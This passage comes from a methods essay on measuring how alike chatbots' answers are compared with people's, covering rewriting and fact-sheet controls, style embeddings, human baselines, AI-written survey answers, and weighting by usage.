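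The rewriting model can also make the answers more alike. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which models paraphrased their own output 15 times and settled into a few recurring wordings. Switching between models or prompts only slightly disturbed the pattern. One round of rewriting should have a smaller effect, but researchers need to measure it.

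The most important check is to rewrite the human answers too. If rewriting raises the similarity between chatbots from 0.82 to 0.84 and between people from 0.70 to 0.73, the gap falls only from 0.12 to 0.11. Without the human answers, one might mistake the rise to 0.84 for evidence of hidden agreement between the chatbots.

Rewriting the answers with models from several companies would show whether the result depends on one of them. The model that rewrites an answer should not also judge it. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) followed this rule when testing whether rewritten research abstracts still revealed the author's native language. But changing the model can't remove habits that all the models share. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) trained a detector on one model's rewrites of mathematics problems, and the detector picked up a style common to language models' rewrites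 in general, mostly in how they phrased and framed a problem. People should therefore rewrite a sample of the answers as well.

People also need to check that the rewriting preserved the content. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and looked for changes in the question, method and other points of substance. For chatbot answers, a similar check should include caveats, which a rewriter may delete as padding. A rewriter that turns "probably safe, but ask your doctor" into "safe" has changed both a fact and a standard answer.

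### Writing up the same facts

The opposite control holds content constant, so that any differences between the responses are in form. Researchers give every chatbot and every person the same sheet of perhaps twelve facts and ask for a 200-word explanation that uses all of them and adds nothing.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) used a similar method to test whether models can imitate ordinary people's writing. It gave the models a summary of what to say, then checked that their texts were close in meaning to the human originals, with similarity scores of at least 0.74. For the fact sheet, it is more reliable to record which of the twelve facts each text includes and which claims it adds.

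Another risk is that chatbots will copy the sheet's wording. If it describes a bridge that "spans" a river, many answers will use "spans" too. Researchers can write the sheet as bare notes, prepare several versions in different words, and give two chatbots different versions when comparing their phrases. A chatbot is also less likely to open with "Great question!" when it is given a set of facts, so researchers need to measure openings and closings separately, on ordinary requests.

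Instead of counting features one by one, researchers can use style embeddings, which are trained to ignore what a text is about. For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as the active voice or contractions. The sentences in a pair mean the same thing, but only one has the feature, or one has much more of it. Training moves the embeddings of sentences that share a feature closer together, even if the sentences are about different things, and moves the embeddings of sentences that differ in the feature apart, even if the sentences mean the same thing.

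The embeddings' separation of style from content is far from complete. In the hardest test, they had to match a sentence with one in the same style about something else, rather than one with the same meaning in another style. They succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing, so content outweighed style in most cases. They did much better on formality (72%) than on contractions (20%) or emoji (15%). In an easier test that did not set content against style, they were right 87% of the time.

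Style embeddings are therefore most useful on the fact-sheet answers, where the content is already the same. None of the 40 features covers headings or lists, so researchers would still have to count those.

### Collecting the human answers

Every convergence score depends on the human baseline, and few studies have one for realistic requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a public collection of conversations. Volunteers had written roughly three answers to each prompt, and the researchers collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with public weights.

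| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

The gap of 0.200 between the first row and the last compares one model with several people, so it mixes a model's repetition of itself with convergence between models. The fair comparison is between two models and two people, and that gap is less than half as large, at 0.093. This is some of the best evidence that chatbots' answers to ordinary requests are more alike than people's. But the models wrote about four times as much as the people (2,337 characters against 585), and length might explain part of the gap. Davey and colleagues checked for this only in the same-model comparison, by cutting answers to 500 characters, which left most human answers whole but reduced most of the models' answers to their openings. Giving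 people and chatbots the same length limit from the start would be better.

The volunteers were writing material for training chatbots, so they may have tried to sound like one. A new study should ask people to answer as they would answer a friend. It should also recruit them from several countries, age groups and levels of education, because a narrow sample, such as the US students in Parikh's comparison, can make people look more alike than they are. Medical and legal requests need a second baseline from professionals, because a chatbot may replace an expert's advice as well as a friend's, and doctors who follow the same guidelines probably agree with each other more than their patients do.

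People also need a way to look things up for the factual questions, or their answers will differ mainly in what they remember. An encyclopedia or a set of books would be better than an ordinary search engine, whose results may begin with an AI summary.

Each person should answer a given prompt once, because the first answer would influence a second written straight after it. Three people per prompt are enough for an average over hundreds of prompts, but too few to show which answers are rare. The effective number of answers also can't exceed the number collected, so its maximum is 3 for three people and 50 for 50 chatbot answers. With 40 prompts and 50 people per prompt, a study needs 2,000 answers, which 400 people could provide by answering five prompts each. Some of them could answer the same prompts again a month later, which would give a rough human equivalent of *w*.

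Researchers need to keep AI-written answers out of the human data. Schaeffer and colleagues withheld the human answers they had collected because they suspected AI use. The risk depends greatly on where researchers recruit participants. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on two sites that pay people to take surveys, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as likely AI users.

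These shares matter because AI-written answers shrink the gap that the study is trying to measure. Suppose two real people's answers have a similarity of 0.60, two chatbots' answers 0.80, and a person's and a chatbot's 0.70. If a share *c* of the supposedly human answers comes from chatbots, the measured human similarity is:

(1 − *c*)² × 0.60 + 2*c*(1 − *c*) × 0.70 + *c*² × 0.80 = 0.60 + 0.20*c*

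When 8% of the answers come from AI, the baseline rises to 0.616 and the measured gap is still most of the true gap of 0.20. When 84% do, the baseline rises to 0.768 and the measured gap almost disappears.

Removing answers that sound like AI would cause the opposite error. It would exclude people who happen to write like chatbots, so the remaining people would seem more different from chatbots than people really are. Judging by the text is also unreliable. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters passed 11 participants whom other evidence had flagged and suspected six whom it had not flagged.

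For that other evidence, Xu and Malkin used software that recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, pasted text into every open question, or both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. These rules don't depend on what an answer says, but they miss people who retype a chatbot's reply, and nobody knows the true number of AI users to check them against.

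Preventing participants from using AI is not simple either. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it. They flagged four of the 50 people who weren't asked, a difference that could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin collected these answers in mid-2025, before AI agents that can fill in a survey by themselves were widely available.

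It is therefore safest to collect at least part of the sample in a supervised room without internet access. If the online answers are more alike than the answers from the room, AI use may be the reason. Answers from before ChatGPT offer another check, and they also avoid the problem that people may have picked up chatbots' habits.

### An example with three chatbots

Suppose researchers carry out this design with three invented chatbots, A, B and C, and remove the failed answers.

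| Measurement | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average of the pairs (*b*) | Same chatbot (*w*) | Two people (*h*) | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer similarity | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Factual content | 66% | 62% | 64% | 64% | 70% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Standard answers | 30% | 36% | 33% | 33% | 80% | 35% | −0.04 |
| Values | 62% | 52% | 60% | 58% | 90% | 60% | −0.07 |
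| Tone and layout | 40% | 55% | 43% | 46% | 85% | 48% | −0.05 |
| Grammar and wording | 9% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.00 |

For factual content, the convergence score is (64 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.80. Answers from two different chatbots share almost as many claims as two answers from the same chatbot. At every other level, answers from two chatbots differ about as much as answers from two people.

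The first row alone doesn't show how the three chatbots differ. A user who asked all three how to start running would read much the same facts about shoes, rest days and building up slowly, but A might recommend a particular nine-week plan, B a running club and C a visit to the doctor. A and C would also give opposite advice in nearly half of dilemmas such as whether to run a charity race next week with a sore knee.

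The controls support this reading. After neutral rewriting, the chatbots score 0.84 and people 0.73. The gap is almost unchanged, so it must come mainly from content. When everyone writes up the same fact sheet, two chatbots are no more alike than two people, and both pairs score 0.90.

The high *w* at the other levels means that each chatbot repeats its own standard answers 80% of the time. Someone who uses only one of them therefore gets little variety, even though the three have not converged.

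### Testing the measures themselves

These results mean little unless the measures track what readers notice. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no measure of similarity in meaning has yet passed a proper test at the scale of current claims. They propose having people judge how similar matched sets of answers are, then finding which automatic measure comes closest to those judgements. The candidates include embeddings, AI judges, shared wording and an effective number based on categories people assigned. The test should use open-ended prompts from real users, current embedding models and many answers per prompt. Any threshold, such as 0.8, should come from the human judgements, not convention.

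They also explain that an AI judge can't simply replace people, because models tend to prefer text that resembles their own, and ratings change with the wording of the instructions and which model is the judge. Embedding-based measures can also be unreliable. In an earlier test that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, these measures became worse at detecting differences in content once researchers had removed the differences in form, which suggests that the measures had partly relied on form.

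A design with five levels needs one more test, to check that each measure changes only when its own level does. Researchers can edit one thing in an answer at a time, by replacing a fact, reversing the recommendation, removing the headings or rewording the sentences. Changing "run the race" to "skip the race" alters one word but reverses the advice, so the values measure should show a complete change and the wording measure almost none. Qiu and colleagues edited layout in this way when they collected human ratings, but they didn't edit values or facts.

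### Language, settings and use

**Prompt language.** Results in English may not hold in other languages. In Davey and colleagues' study, two models were more alike than two people in 12 of the 13 languages, but less alike in Basque. Some small models wrote incoherent text in languages such as Basque and Japanese, which makes models look more varied. The volunteers had also written different prompts in each language, so differences between languages could come from the topics. A new study needs the same prompts in every language to compare languages, and local prompts to show what users of each language experience. Native speakers should supply the baseline for both.

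The chatbot apps that most people use add the company's instructions, called a system prompt, to every request, while researchers usually test the models without them. If one company tells its chatbot to be brief and another does not, the chatbots' answers could differ in length even if the underlying models are alike. Running each test without a system prompt, with one shared system prompt and in the public app would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. The app tests need new accounts so that the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations.

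**Web search.** Search can lead chatbots to make different claims because they read different pages, or the same claims because they read the same pages. Researchers could test chatbots with search off, with search on, and with the same set of pages given to each. If two chatbots make different claims with search on but the same claims from the shared pages, the difference comes from their choice of sources.

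**Weighting by use.** An unweighted average over pairs of chatbots measures how alike the chatbots are, but it counts a product with a billion users the same as one with a thousand. To measure similarity among the answers people receive, researchers should weight each chatbot by its share of conversations and each type of request by how often people make it. In the example, two answers contain the same standard answer 80% of the time if they come from one chatbot and 33% of the time if they come from two different ones. If people use all three chatbots equally, two random users who make the same request get the same standard answer 49% of the time. If A has 80% of the users and the others have 10% each, the figure rises to 64%, although none of the chatbots has changed.
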